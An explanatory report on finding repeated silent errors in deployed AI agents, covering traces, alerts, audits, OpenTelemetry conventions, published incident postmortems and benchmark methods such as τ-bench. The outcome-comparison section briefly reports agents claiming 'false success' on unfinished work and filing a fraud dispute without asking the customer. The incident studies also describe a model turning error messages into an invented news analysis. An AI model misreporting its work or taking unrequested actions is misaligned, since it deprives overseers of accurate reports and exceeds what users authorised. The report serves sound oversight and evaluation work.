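# Finding repeated errors in deployed AI agents: alerts, audits and comparison with expected outcomes

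## What does it mean to watch a deployed agent for repeated errors?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or code. Companies deploy agents to answer customers, write software and process documents, and usually nobody reads every result. An agent can therefore make the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Watching an agent for repeated errors means keeping records of what it did, comparing them with what it should have done, and looking for failures that share a cause and that one fix would prevent.

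Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles 400 refund requests a day. For each request, the agent must check the order, apply the shop's 30-day rule (it accepts returns up to 30 days after delivery) and refund exactly what the customer paid. A run is one complete attempt at one request, and each message, tool call or tool result in it is a step. The run starts with the customer's message. The model responds with a call to the order database. The software around the model executes the call and returns the delivery date, list price and amount charged as text. The model then works out whether the 30 days have passed, calls the payment tool with an amount, gets a confirmation and writes a reply to the customer. The run's trace is the stored record of its steps.

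In *A Survey on AgentOps*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) represent a run as a sequence σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ) of system states s and actions a. A function f(σ) equals 1 if the run accomplishes its task and 0 if it fails. Step i is the faulty step if f(σ) = 0 and a correct action in its place would have made f equal 1. They take this definition from earlier work but find it too narrow, because the instructions someone wrote before the run also affect the result, and a run that finishes normally may still end in a wrong answer.

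### Why healthy signals can accompany wrong answers

Operators of web services have long watched availability (whether the service answers), response time and the share of requests that return an error code. Suppose the refund agent passes the list price to the payment tool instead of the amount charged. On a full-price order the two are the same. On an order with a 20% discount, a customer who paid €64 gets €80 back. If 20 of the day's 400 requests concern orders like this one, the shop overpays by €320 a day, or €9,600 over 30 days, in 600 separate runs. The payment tool still confirms every refund, replies arrive in seconds and the error count stays at zero. Few customers will complain, since the mistake is in their favour. This is a silent failure, one in which every automatic indicator looks normal, and such failures can go on for weeks.

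Practitioners describe the same pattern. A post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source infrastructure software, describes one team's months of running agents in production. The agents looped, invented facts and produced plausible but subtly wrong output, all without crashing. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, describes an agent that retries a failed tool call until it works. Snowflake, a data-storage company, describes agents that retrieve the wrong information and still complete the request. Two of the three have a product to sell and none gives a count, so these accounts can't show how common silent failures are. Such failures are possible, though, because a success code from the payment tool confirms only that the tool processed the request, whether or not €80 was the right amount.

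### Four kinds of check

Testing before release runs the agent on prepared requests whose expected outcomes the team already knows. An expected outcome is the result, and where it matters the procedure, that a run should have produced. Testing finds errors in the situations someone thought to include, such as a parcel delivered 30 days ago, another delivered 31 days ago, or an order with a discount code. A discounted order in the test set could have exposed the overpayment before it cost the shop money. But no test set covers changes made after release, such as another team renaming a field in the order database or the shop starting to sell gift cards. The same request can also produce different outputs, as Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, on the blog of the vendor TrueFoundry. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that the agent is free of a fault that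 appears in one run out of fifty.

Checks during a run can block a step before it takes effect. For the refund agent, a few lines of ordinary code could compare each refund with the amount charged and stop any that exceeds it. The team in the CNCF post caps the number of iterations, limits calls to each tool and blocks identical consecutive calls, because a tight loop can use up a budget in seconds, before any notification goes out. These checks catch violations that are visible within one run and break a rule someone can state in advance. They miss anything that happens outside the step they check. For example, if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, it makes no payment call, so a check on payments can't catch the error.

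An alert rule notifies a named person or system when measured data meets a set condition. Applied to many runs together, it can find a shift that isn't visible in any single run. For example, if the share of refused requests climbs from 12% to 19% after someone edits the agent's instructions, the increase can look wrong even though each refusal may look reasonable by itself. Which errors a rule catches depends largely on what it measures. The CNCF post recommends an alert when one session costs several times the agent's recent average, and treats cost as the best early sign of trouble. This is sensible for loops but useless for the discount error, because a run with the wrong amount uses about as many tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) as a run with the right one. Tracking the total paid out is hardly better. If 300 requests a day end in a refund averaging €60, the shop pays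 out €18,000, and an extra €320 adds less than 2%. An error that has been there since the first day is even harder to detect, because it is part of the baseline, the normal level against which the rule measures change.

Regular audits are planned examinations of runs, or of the checks themselves, that don't depend on an alert. They can find errors for which nobody wrote a rule, including errors the agent has made since it was first deployed. But they find errors late, and what they find depends on which runs the auditor picks. In the CNCF post, software analyses completed traces for duration, cost, number of tool calls and loops, and people review only the runs it flags. A discounted order would look ordinary on all of those measures, so nobody would review it. Sentry describes a daily task in which a model reads a mix of failed and successful runs and files a ticket for any new problem that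 doesn't already have one. This is better suited to finding silent failures, because those are among the runs that appear successful. Neither source reports how many faults its procedure finds.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Each of these checks can miss faulty runs or flag sound ones, so it takes two numbers to describe its accuracy. Suppose that on one day 20 of the 400 refund runs are faulty, for various reasons, and the shop has a judge model (a language model that grades another model's runs against written criteria) review all 400.

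| | Run is faulty | Run is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Check flags the run | 16 | 19 |
| Check passes the run | 4 | 361 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty runs that the check flags, here 16 / (16 + 4) = 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that it flags, here 19 / (19 + 361) = 5%. Neither rate means much alone, because a check that flags every run detects 100% of faults and a check that flags no runs raises no false alarms. Although it finds no faults, the check that flags no runs would be 95% accurate here, because 380 of the 400 runs are sound.

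A check with a low false-alarm rate can still flag mostly sound runs. Of the 35 flags in the table, 16 are correct, or 46%. If only 4 runs in 400 were faulty and both rates stayed the same, the check would on average flag 3.2 faulty runs and 19.8 sound ones. About 14% of its flags would then be correct, because faults would be rarer.

The detection rate is also the harder of the two to measure, because someone has to find the four faulty runs among the 365 that the check passed. A team that reviews only flagged runs can fill in only the top row of the table, which shows how often a flag is right. To learn how many faulty runs the check misses, the team also has to read some of the runs that weren't flagged.

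A check that misses one instance of a repeated error is likely to miss the others, because failures with a common cause tend to look alike. For example, a judge model whose criteria do not mention discounts is likely to pass every run with the discount error. If misses were random, even a check with a detection rate of 20% would be good enough, because with 20 such runs a day it would miss all of them on only about 1% of days (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). A check with an overall detection rate of 80% can still miss every error of one kind, which is a reason to compute the rate separately for each known kind.

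### What a useful trace records

All of this requires traces that show what the faulty runs have in common. In the discount case, the decisive evidence is that the agent sent 80 to the payment tool after the order database had returned a list price of 80 and a charged amount of 64. Without the tools' arguments and results, the 20 faulty traces would show the same tools in the same order as the sound ones.

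If the trace names the model, the version of the prompt (the written instructions the agent works under) and the version of each tool, the team can compare the error rate before and after each change. If it also records the customer segment, such as country or type of account, the team can see whether an error is concentrated in one group. Errors can also be concentrated in one type of order, as with the discount error, which affects 5% of all runs but every run with a discounted order.

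The trace also needs a key, such as a ticket number or refund transaction identifier, that links the run to what happened later. The key should be stored both in the trace and in the shop's other systems, so that when a customer reopens a ticket or the accounts department reverses a refund, staff can use it to find the run. Reopened tickets can reveal refunds that were wrongly refused, but a customer who received €16 too much has no reason to reopen one, so that error will surface only if someone reconciles the accounts.

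*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares logging methods by ten criteria. Three concern where the record arises (the whole run, single calls to models or tools, messages between agents) and two concern how software captures it. The other five concern content: the state of the participants, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, any stated reasoning, and the permissions behind each action. Identifiers, timestamps and a success status do not satisfy the criterion for inputs and results, which agrees with the discount case. Wang, Sun and colleagues also find that a detailed log may still lack sufficient evidence. None of the ten criteria covers what happened after the run, so a method could meet them all and still leave the refund team unable to connect a trace with a reversed payment.

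### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software emits traces, metrics and logs, so that operators can send them to whichever storage system they choose. Its conventions for generative AI define the names and meanings of the fields. A trace is made up of nested spans, which are timed records of individual operations. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the usual structure, with one span for the agent's whole invocation and, beneath it, a span for each model call and each tool execution. A refund run would produce an agent span with three model calls and two tool calls under it.

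The fields are in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, and those for tool calls are in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. As of April 2026, they met some of the refund team's needs better than others.

| What the team needs | What the conventions offer | When software records it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model requested and model that responded | Normally |
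| Prompt version | A version for the agent as a whole; the full text of the instructions | Version if available; text only if the operator opts in |
| Tool version | Tool name, type and description, but no version | – |
| Tool arguments and results | A field for each, with a warning about sensitive content | Only if the operator opts in |
| Customer segment | Nothing among the required or recommended agent fields | – |
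| Link to later events | A conversation identifier that can serve as the key | If available |

Operators can fill most of the gaps by adding their own tags. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explains in its agent software documentation how to tag every span with the end user and the customer organisation. Without those tags, the records identify only the credential of the company that runs the agent. A team can also raise the agent's version number each time it edits the prompt. The conventions include a standard event for recording an evaluator's score and explanation, though Wang stresses that OpenTelemetry performs no evaluation itself.

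The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the generative-AI part in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. In June 2026 the project moved this part into its own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice on the old page, confirms that nobody maintains the earlier copy. According to Wang, the new repository was labelled "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. Fngi (2026), a Taiwanese practitioner, still described the conventions as unstable in a blog post of 8 October, *Day 29｜展望*. The post warns that when an update renames a field, a dashboard that filters on the old name can lose part of its data without any error. It recommends treating field names as a versioned contract, converting them to one form on export, and checking regularly that the dashboard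 covers the runs it should.

Adoption is uneven too. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, tells its customers how to remap records that do not follow the conventions. It cites Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as a program that sets many of the standard fields itself, but Claude Code keeps its own names for spans, according to Anthropic's documentation. Support from the large providers is growing. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic put trace export from its developer platform into public beta in October. Adding traces to a new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's November post *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of that work under engineers'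 review.

Traces can also go missing. In Anthropic's agent software, telemetry is off until the operator enables it. If the receiving system is unreachable, the agent keeps running and, by default, the program discards the records without reporting an error. Records still in memory when the process dies are also lost. Comparing the number of traces with the number of refund requests in the shop's own database would reveal that traces are missing.

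### The cost of keeping everything

Agent traces are large partly because the model receives the whole conversation so far at each call, so a trace that stores the full input of every call stores the early messages many times. If each call adds 4 kilobytes to the conversation, n calls take up 4 × n(n + 1)/2 kilobytes. A refund run with three calls needs 24 kilobytes, and 400 such runs a day need less than 10 megabytes. An agent that makes 100 calls per run needs about 20 megabytes per run, or 8 gigabytes a day at the same number of runs. Storage is hardly an obstacle for the refund desk, but it can be for long-running agents. Snowflake, which sells storage for such records, reports that teams sample or discard records to save money and then find gaps when they investigate.

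Sampling works poorly for rare errors. If the shop keeps one run in ten at random, it keeps about 2 of the day's 20 faulty runs, and the trace behind any particular complaint is missing nine times out of ten. The shop also can't favour faulty runs if it decides at the start of each run whether to keep it. OpenTelemetry lists the kind of operation, the provider, the requested model and the server as important for that decision, and none of them shows the result. A workable compromise is to keep the bare structure of every run, and the full content for a limited period that is longer than the delay before the outcome is known. If the accounts department reconciles refunds once a month and the shop deletes content after a week, the content will be gone by the time the first reversed refund is found.

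For an agent that handles names, addresses and payments, privacy limits what can be logged more than storage does. OpenTelemetry advises that software leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the operator opts in, citing storage cost, regulation and the need for separate access rights. If an operator does want the content, OpenTelemetry suggests recording it directly on the spans only when volume and privacy rules allow, for instance before release. In production, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls and a reference in the trace. Some laws, however, require operators to keep logs. The CNCF post recommends removing credentials and personal data before logging, since people will search the log during every incident. The refund team can delete the customer's name and card number this way, as long as it keeps the delivery date, the amount charged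 and the amount refunded.

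## How have repeated errors stayed hidden for weeks?

Operators rarely publish dated accounts of errors that their own checks missed. Three are detailed enough to compare. Anthropic published two, one about its coding agent Claude Code in spring 2026 and one about the servers behind its models in summer 2025. The third is by Wei Wu, an independent researcher who runs a personal assistant and documented 22 of its failures. People found most of these errors by noticing something odd in the output while the automatic checks still passed.

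### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code reads and edits files and runs commands for programmers. In March 2026 users complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect the API, which other companies use to call the models directly.

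| Change | In effect | Days | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March – 7 April | 34 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | 15 | Sessions on the same models after more than an hour idle |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 – 20 April | 4 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

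A programmer who kept the default effort setting and worked in short sessions had one problem for almost five weeks. Another who set the effort to high but left sessions open overnight had a different problem for two weeks. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes was active. Together, the complaints looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

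The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because the high setting sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen, and results in its tests were only slightly worse at medium. It told users about the change in a dialog, and most kept the new default. Anthropic made this trade-off deliberately and later judged it wrong, whereas the change of 26 March contained a bug.

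#### How the agent lost its reasoning

With each call, Claude Code normally sends the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning, so the model can see why it made its previous edits and tool calls. Anthropic's servers cache recent input, which makes the next call cheaper and faster. They delete the cached input after a period of inactivity, so the next call requires processing the whole conversation again. Anthropic therefore wanted Claude Code to remove old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to shrink the expensive first request. Claude Code would then go back to sending the full reasoning history.

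Instead, it removed reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose a programmer works through twenty turns, takes a 70-minute lunch break and comes back for ten more. By the thirtieth turn the model had only its most recent block of reasoning, when it should have had the reasoning from every turn since lunch. If the programmer sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the model lost even the reasoning behind its current step. The agent still had a record of what it had done but not of why, so it repeated itself and chose tools oddly.

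The bug also changed the input on each turn, so the cached copy no longer matched. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported that their usage limits ran out too quickly, which seemed unrelated to the other complaints the bug caused.

#### Why the tests passed

The faulty code got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. A test would have revealed the bug only if it included or simulated an hour's pause and then continued for several turns. Two unrelated changes made the bug harder to reproduce. One was an internal experiment with message queues. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

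Anthropic calls the idle session a corner case, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, used such sessions routinely. He had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones. One person's habits don't show how common idle sessions are, and Anthropic gives no figure. But the testers could have judged whether the case was worth testing by counting how often users resume a session after an hour.

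The limit on replies was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final response. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Effects of this size are easy to miss. If an agent normally passes 70% of the tasks in a 500-task test, the difference in pass rate between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points from chance alone, which is about as large as a real three-point drop.

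After finding the reasoning bug, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced it. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one known bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound code. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 only after fixing the bug.

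#### What the users contributed

Anthropic credits its users with making the diagnosis possible, especially those who sent examples through the program's feedback command or posted reproducible ones online. Their reports took weeks to lead to a diagnosis. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company first implied that nothing was wrong, then attributed the problems to deliberate changes it had announced.

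One of the most detailed complaints came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), analyses 6,852 session files, and its totals match those in Laurenzo's post. The agent read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files that it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Anyone with traces can compute such numbers without judging the quality of the code.

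The timing only partly fits Anthropic's explanation, because the ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the effort change. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, pointed to two causes: the medium effort default and the launch on 9 February of Opus 4.6, which sets its own reasoning length. He also objected that a display setting had kept reasoning out of the stored session files, so the analysis might have treated hidden reasoning as missing.

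This objection does not affect the counts of reads and edits. However, the same user began running many more sessions at once, on more projects, in early March, so the mix of work may have changed along with the agent. Claude also wrote the analysis, using one team's data. The analysis includes a script that caught the agent stopping too early or avoiding responsibility. The script intervened about ten times a day from 8 March and never before then. But the user had added each phrase it matched in response to an incident, so the earlier zero is weak evidence that the agent had not behaved this way before.

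Cherny's reply did not mention the bug that discarded reasoning. When a company already knows of a deliberate change that could explain the complaints, it has less reason to look for a second cause.

### Anthropic's servers, August and September 2025

Seven months earlier, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) had described faults in the infrastructure that runs its models. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent more of them to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic started deploying a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and finished on its own platform by 16 September.

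Two more bugs began in late August. One, a misconfiguration, occasionally made the models produce stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese ones in an English answer. Anthropic rolled it back after eight days and added a test for unexpected characters.

The other bug affected how the software chose each token. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks from the most probable ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find them, but with certain configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), this method returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this flaw. Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The resulting errors depended on which operations ran before and after and on whether debugging tools were switched on,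 so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

#### Shares of requests and shares of users

Anthropic wrote in its first public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that a bug had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September. That was accurate for most of August, but about 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

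The two figures are compatible because one user makes many requests. If each request goes wrong independently with probability p, a user who makes n requests has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of being affected at least once. At p = 0.8%, this chance reaches 30% after about 45 requests, which a coding agent can make in a single task. At p = 16%, it reaches 29% after two requests.

The requests were not actually independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". After one request went to the wrong server, later ones in the same exchange were likely to go there too. We can illustrate the effect with 1,000 users who each make 45 requests in three sessions of 15, where 0.8% of all requests are misrouted.

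| | Each request routed separately | Each session routed as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 360 of 45,000 | 360 of 45,000 |
| Users affected | about 303 | about 24 |
| Misrouted requests per affected user | about 1.2 | about 15 |

Separate routing gives many people one poor answer each, which they may dismiss, while sticky routing gives a few people an entire bad session when everyone around them reports that the service is fine. Anthropic's routing was between the two. Its 30% figure shows that the problem reached many users, but not how many had a bad session rather than a single bad message.

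The more requests are misrouted, the more the overall failure rate rises. Suppose misrouting makes a request 20 percentage points more likely to fail. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by 0.16 points, too little to see on an ordinary chart. If 16% are misrouted, it rises by 3.2 points. An operator who compared failure rates on the two types of server would see the full 20-point gap from the first day, given enough requests and a record of which server handled each one.

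The rate of misrouting also depended on the platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, so customers on those two platforms had good reason to contradict complaints from people who used Anthropic's own service.

#### Why the investigation started late

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An evaluation that scores only the final result counts such a run as a success. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. These rules protect users, but they left engineers with fewer examples to help them reproduce the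 bugs.

Anthropic also lacked a clear way to link complaints to its own recent changes. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but staff did not immediately connect the two. An earlier fault in the same infrastructure, affecting the models Opus 4 and 4.1, lasted only 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025).

Anthropic said it would use more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems. In spring 2026, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. The new faults were in Claude Code and related products, so an evaluation that called the model directly would have missed them.

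### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a system with one user, whereas both Anthropic episodes concern services with very many. Wu's assistant runs on a single Mac, sends messages through WhatsApp and Discord, and carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes and news. It uses eight model providers and has 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks.

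Wu included every silent failure between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system and led to a full written analysis. Each analysis had to include a timeline and separately identify the event that triggered the failure, the design flaw that spread it and the gap that concealed it. Wu sorted the 22 incidents into five classes by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
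|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | The messaging app folded messages above about 4,000 characters, which changed how every long message looked |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and worked without its filter for five days |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | A provider's free quota ran out, but the operator saw only a generic server error |
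| Fabrication from polluted input | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Missed operational steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished, tested daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent recorded in a file with an ordinary-looking name that a task was complete. The surrounding software treated that file as a control file, and its contents made the model answer every message with a short acknowledgement code. Another component removed these codes before messages were sent, so the user received nothing.

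In the 60-day case, a backup to an external drive failed because macOS denied scheduled processes access to the disk. The same restriction blocked the tools meant to find the cause, so they returned empty output, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six other explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log.

Wu argues that how long an error stays hidden depends on how far the fault is from anything that observes it, and that the complexity of the code matters little. The backup case fits this explanation well. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because it is based on 22 incidents and there is no independent measure of that distance.

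#### How an error page became an industry analysis

One job runs every night and looks for themes across about 290 notes. A model first extracts signals from the notes in batches, and then a model combines the signals into a digest for the user.

One night the notes contained a malformed character from a web page. The character interrupted the program as it wrote its request to the model, so the request arrived incomplete and the receiving software rejected it with an HTTP 400 error. The program logged the error to the same output channel that the next step read as the model's answer. The error message went into the store of extracted signals, and more error messages followed.

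In the second stage, the model received error messages and an instruction to find themes in them. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), but no such crisis appeared in the notes. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest, and no check reported a problem.

Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" because the error reaches the user as fluent, believable text. The most important repair was a single redirection that sent log messages to a separate channel, so the next step could not process them as content. Wu also added handling for malformed characters and warnings in the prompts, which he regards as the last line of defence.

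Plausible output can hide a failure even when a model didn't write it. In one weekly review job, the call to the model failed, and a simple fallback script sent out leftover headings as the review. The script also recorded the model call as successful, whether or not it had worked. The output looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

#### Who found the failures, and how far the figures reach

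A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures. The clues were simple, such as a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis that had not arrived the day before. Wu then set aside half an hour a week to read the output, and this reading continued to find more failures than the automatic checks.

Wu describes the shares as qualitative and gives no count behind the 70%. The share for unit tests is near zero because he included only silent failures, which excludes any error that a test caught. The 70% is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faulty messages the same reader accepted. Wu also notes that this operator may be unusually attentive.

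Wu and Claude classified the incidents, and no independent annotators repeated the work, so there is no measure of agreement. Wu thinks reasonable observers might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents count as silent. Claude also helped build and run the system, helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper, though the records are public and others can check them. The study covers one system over eight weeks, so its frequencies can't be generalized to other systems. It also omits any failure that was still hidden in June, so the longest delay before discovery may well exceed 60 days.

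### What the three records have in common

In all three cases, tests passed because they examined something other than what users had. Many Anthropic staff used a different version of Claude Code than users did, and the company's server evaluations were too noisy to distinguish a working system from a broken one. Some of Wu's tests arranged their files according to the same wrong assumption as the code, so they missed the error. Unrelated software often hid the fault too. The display change hid the reasoning bug, and the old workaround hid the token error.

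Anthropic and Wu were delayed at different points. Anthropic received complaints early in both episodes, but took weeks to distinguish them from the usual complaints and link them to a change. Wu received no complaints, so his failures lasted until he noticed something wrong, which he estimates took ten to a hundred times as long as the repair. Anthropic would have gained most from recording the software version and server type with each complaint, while the useful step for Wu was reading the output on a schedule.

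All three accounts come from the operators and describe faults they found and fixed, so we can't tell from them how many others remain. They also come from settings where somebody looked at the output and could tell it was wrong. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* points out that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but may go unnoticed in an automated pipeline until three tasks later.

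## How is a run compared with its expected outcome?

Whether a refund of €80 is an error depends on how much the shop owed the customer. If it owed €64, a check can find the error only if someone has put that expected amount into a form that software or a reader can apply. The choice of expectation also matters, because Anthropic and Wu both had many checks that passed while users received bad output.

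Teams state expectations in six main ways. Here they are for the order that cost €64 after a discount.

| Form | For the refund agent | What it misses | When it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state of the database | The order has one refund of €64, and no other record has changed | A wrong procedure or a misleading reply | Right after the run |
| Required and forbidden steps | Look up the order before paying; never edit the customer's bank details | Correct steps with wrong values | During the run or right after |
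| Rules that always hold | Refunds on an order never exceed the amount charged | Refunds that are too small, wrongful refusals | Before the payment takes effect |
| Reference answer | The reply promises €64 | Anything that happened outside the reply | Right after the run |
| Judge model with written criteria | The agent applied the 30-day rule and explained the result correctly | Whatever the criteria leave out | Usually within minutes |
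| Later events | No reversal, reopened ticket or bank dispute within 60 days | Errors that nobody notices or reports | After days or months |

A check of the agent's steps misses the discount error, because the agent correctly looks up the order before paying the refund. Checking the final state or the rule on total refunds exposes the error, and so does comparing the €80 in the reply with the €64 in the reference answer. A judge model may miss it unless its criteria include comparing the payment with the amount charged.

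Someone has to work out the correct final state and reference answer separately for each request. A team can do this for a few hundred prepared tests. For live requests, ordinary code can sometimes compute the expected outcome, in this example from the 30-day rule and the amount charged. But the agent still has to read the message and work out which order the customer means, and this code can't check whether the agent picked the right one.

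Checking a run against rules or required steps takes no prepared answer, but many rules are hard to turn into code. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that act on behalf of patients, has 210 rules that an agent must not break. Software enforces 76 as forbidden actions. The other 134 concern conduct and require someone to judge the transcript, so they do not affect the score. Lists of required steps can also be too strict. If the list names one lookup tool and the agent finds the same order with another, the check wrongly reports a failure.

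A judge model can check rules that code can't, if its criteria are specific. *DUET* (2026), a method that improves an agent and its grader together, includes a set of criteria for customer-service runs. The judge must support every credited success and every alleged failure with observable evidence. The trace counts as proof of what the agent saw and attempted, and the database as proof of what changed. The judge must also grade the agent on what it could have known at the time, and give correctness and policy more weight than empathy or polish. Under these criteria, a friendly reply can't make up for an incorrect €80 refund, but the agent isn't to blame if the order database returned the wrong amount. Judge models also make mistakes, so a team has to compare their verdicts with human ones.

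Of the six forms, only later events can reveal an error that nobody predicted, but they are slow and ambiguous. A customer may reverse a correct refund after deciding to keep the item. If the shop allows 60 days for disputes, a run from last week could still be disputed. Counting such runs as correct because nobody has disputed them yet would make recent weeks look better than older ones.

### Comparing final states

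*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) made the final state of a database the standard test for customer-service agents. The researchers work at Sierra, a company that builds such agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a simulated database. In the retail version, the database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. For each task, the researchers wrote the customer's instructions and listed the database changes that a correct run makes.

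In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If the policy allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. In a correct run, the agent makes only one change to the database, returning the bottle with the refund going to a particular credit card, and its messages include the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The score is r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and r_output is 1 if the agent gave all the required information. The score doesn't depend on how many records the agent reads or how it words its messages.

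This comparison works only if each task has exactly one correct final state. If the instructions didn't say which card to use, two correct runs could end in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every task with few or no successes.

Comparing states catches errors that are hard to see in an agent's own account of its work. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) describes a run that produced an excellent market briefing but wrote the appointments to a file instead of creating them in the calendar. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls it "false success" when an agent claims to have finished but the database shows that it hasn't. The comparison also catches unrequested changes. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* describes models that correctly order a replacement card and then file a fraud dispute without asking the customer.

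But when the correct outcome is to change nothing, an agent that does nothing also passes. *Veritas* (2026), which examines the checks in agent benchmarks, found tasks like this in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The same problem arises when the refund agent receives a request made 45 days after delivery. The expected state is an unchanged database, which is also the result if the agent crashes on the first step. To distinguish a correct refusal from a crash, the check must also require a reply that refuses the refund and gives the reason.

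### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Coding benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programmers who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but an agent handling a customer's refund gets only one attempt.

If an agent made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For example, if the refund agent handles a test request correctly in four of five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10 = 60%.

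Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. Comparing pass^k with the single-attempt rate therefore shows whether failures are scattered or recur on the same tasks.

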